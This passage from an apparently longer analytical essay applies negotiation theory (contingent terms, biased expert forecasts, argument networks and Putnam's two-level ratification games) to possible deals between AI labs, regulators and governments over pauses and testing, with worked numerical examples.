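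Negotiators can be honest more safely after they have signed a deal. A buyer who urgently needs the domain has good reason to hide the deadline while negotiating the price, but can reveal it after signing and ask for a quick transfer. An older system, Inspire, improved only 21 of 163 inefficient deals. It relied on preferences that people stated before the negotiation and didn't let them change those preferences afterwards. Users of a similar system said that their preferences had shifted while they bargained.

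Labs would have more to lose from such honesty than people selling a web domain to a stranger, because a lab that reveals a weakness after one deal will face the same regulator in the next. A lab would also need an intermediary it trusted, and Google might not want to confide in a model made by OpenAI.

### Preferences that depend on forecasts

What a party will accept can also change because it has learned something. Let π be the chance that dangerous AI would arrive during the period of a proposed pause. If it would, the pause prevents harm worth h to the party but costs it the advantage g that it might have gained by racing. The pause also costs c whatever happens. It is then worth

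π(h − g) − c.

If having no deal is worth 0, h is 10, g is 4 and c is 1, the party should accept when π is at least 1/6, or about 17%.

Forecasters disagree about π by far more than that. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

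The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. The two groups answered different questions about half a year apart, so the gap between their dates overstates their disagreement.

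Suppose the proposed pause covers 2027. One party sees a 50% chance that dangerous AI would arrive that year. Another expects it around 2050 and puts the chance for 2027 at 2%. The table gives the value of a pause that starts immediately and of one that starts only if agreed warning signs appear, assuming the signs would appear in time and never give a false alarm.

| Chance of dangerous AI in 2027 | Advantage from racing, g | Immediate pause | Pause only after warning signs |
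|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | −0.88 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 2% | 12 | −1.04 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 12 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

When racing is worth 4, the two parties can't agree on an immediate pause, but both would accept the contingent term, which the sceptic expects will almost never apply. When racing is worth 12, a party becomes even less willing to pause if it comes to believe that dangerous AI is close. Contingent terms can therefore resolve a dispute about timing, but not one about whether winning is worth the danger. Nor does expecting dangerous AI sooner necessarily make a deal more likely.

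A contingent term is partly a bet, and one side may know more about the odds. Fearon cites John Harsanyi's argument that two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If a lab readily promises to pause once AI doubles the speed of its research, it may know that this point is far off or that nobody outside could measure the change. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, and a lab would know about such a speedup before anyone else. A regulator should therefore ask to see the lab's data before accepting the trigger.

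Review dates let the parties adjust a deal as their forecasts change. An annual review might be too slow, since the AI Futures Project's forecast moved by more than a year in a single update. But a party whose alternative has improved can use each review to demand better terms on everything. The parties could limit this by letting reviews change only the terms that depend on the forecast, such as the length of a pause, and not inspection rights.

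### Believers and interested experts

Forecasters can influence a negotiation. Sebenius's 1992 article responded to research on "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about a problem and what to do about it. He described them as natural coalitions of "believers", who mainly want to get a policy adopted rather than to gain materially. As they win people over, they change the perceived ZOPA. In the first pair of rows in the table, persuading the sceptic that the odds are 17%, rather than even, would be enough to make the immediate pause acceptable.

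Sebenius argued that knowledge and power work together in bargaining, and that studies of epistemic communities lacked a theory of how experts bargain. The AI Futures Project fits his description of believers, since it both forecasts superintelligence and recommends delaying it. The project may want a delay because of its forecasts, so its policy views are no reason to dismiss the dates it predicts for superintelligence. Those dates would be more persuasive, though, if opponents of a pause independently reached similar ones.

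Officials have more reason to doubt an expert who works for one of the parties. Suppose an official puts the chance of danger at 10%. A neutral expert would warn of danger 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, so a warning should raise the official's estimate to 50%. An expert whose employer wants the deal might also warn 90% of the time when the danger is real, but 60% of the time when it isn't. That expert's warning should raise the estimate to only about 14%, which is not enough for the official to sign.

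Officials may not even know in which direction an AI lab's claims are biased. A lab can attract investors by predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon, or it can avoid regulation by playing down the danger. Its warnings are more convincing when it also gives something up, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model it had planned to release.

Neutral estimates, like those from the MIT model in the seabed talks, are a partial remedy. A panel of independent forecasters has less at stake than the labs, but its members usually can't see unreleased models, and many of the best-informed people work for the labs. Labs could give neutral evaluators confidential access and let them publish only their conclusions, though other experts would struggle to check those conclusions.

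### Finding a zone from people's reasons

A party may oppose a term for a reason that a change elsewhere in the deal could address. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, developed a method for finding such changes in peace agreements. They represent each person's thinking as a network in which reasons support or oppose clauses, and clauses support or oppose whole agreements. A formula converts the network into a strength between 0 and 1 for each agreement, with 0.5 as neutral. They then merge both sides' networks and count every agreement above 0.5 as part of the ZOPA.

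In one example, an Israeli wants Palestinians to recognise Israel but opposes a freeze on settlements, while a Palestinian wants the freeze but opposes recognition. Each also accepts some argument for the clause they dislike, which weakens their opposition, and the agreement containing both clauses is the strongest.

However, the merged zone also includes recognition without a freeze, because strong support on one side outweighs opposition on the other. The Palestinian likes this agreement less than no change, so it would be outside the ZOPA as usually defined.

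Cavatorta and Rago compared their method with survey data from 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians, who had ranked 64 possible agreements. The two rankings correlated moderately (0.45). A majority of the combined sample preferred 56 of the agreements to the status quo, and the method selected 63. The reported accuracy figures imply that it included all eight agreements that lacked majority support and left out one that had it. The method may therefore help rank proposals, but in this test it failed to identify the unacceptable ones.

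A mediator could still use the basic idea with AI labs. If a lab opposes government testing because it fears leaks, testers could work on the lab's premises. If it fears delay, the deal could limit how long the tests take. Cavatorta and Rago assume people state their opinions truthfully, but a lab that wants no testing can keep inventing new objections.

### Divided parties

A negotiator may also agree to a deal that their own side then rejects. The political scientist Robert Putnam analysed this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other while each also needs approval from people at home, such as legislators, voters or interest groups. Putnam's term for the set of deals these people would approve is a "win-set", and a deal can succeed only if it falls inside the win-sets of both sides.

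Suppose the United States and China are dividing 100 units of gain from an agreement. The American president would accept 30 and China needs at least 40, so the American share could be anything from 30 to 60. If the Senate insists on at least 50, the range shrinks to 50–60. The president can then truthfully tell China that a lower offer would fail at home, which helps the American side. If the Senate insists on 65, no deal is possible. A president may also exaggerate the Senate's demands, so China again can't be sure what the other side would accept.

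Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get a deal approved. Inspectors would help little with the second kind, because the government might have negotiated sincerely.

The American win-set is changing. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills blamed on data centres. The law firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

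These concerns differ from fear of superintelligence. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election result is therefore weak evidence that voters would accept the drawbacks of a pause. But it gives legislators a reason to combine frontier model testing with child protection or help with electricity costs in one bill, which could attract votes that testing alone would not.

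Suppose President Trump would sign an AI law with a strictness of up to 4 on a 10-point scale. If the old Congress would pass nothing stricter than 2 and the new one nothing weaker than 3, the range of possible laws moves from 0–2 to 3–4. But if the new majority refuses anything below 5, no bill becomes law unless two-thirds of both houses override the veto, even though the new Congress cares more about AI.

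If the United States joins an international deal by treaty, two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. An executive agreement, which the president makes without a Senate vote, is quicker, but a later president can usually abandon it. A foreign government that remembers how a new US administration reopened the seabed talks in 1981 might reasonably demand a treaty.

Labs have their own versions of ratification. L's totals in the worked example could hide a disagreement like this one, with invented scores on a common scale:

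| Group inside L | Testing and safe harbour | Reports and safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | −4 | 22 |
| Research staff | 6 | 5 |
| Safety team | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 25 |

L can't accept testing if investors can block a deal, and it can't accept the reports if the safety team can. If both groups can block a deal, L can't accept either, although each would benefit the company as a whole.

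Formal authority is a poor guide to who can block a lab's decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without them. Safety teams rarely have a formal veto either, but if their members resign in protest, a commitment meant to reassure the public loses much of its value.

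Negotiators can plan for ratification by working out early whose approval they need and including something in the deal for each group. Congress has sometimes agreed in advance to vote on trade deals without amending them, so that foreign governments know it can't reopen individual terms. A lab's chief executive could similarly get the board's approval for a range of terms before talks begin. But consulting more people increases the risk of leaks and encourages each group to ask for a concession. Consultation also can't bind people who don't yet hold office. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a pause that lasts beyond then would need the support of a successor whom nobody can consult today.
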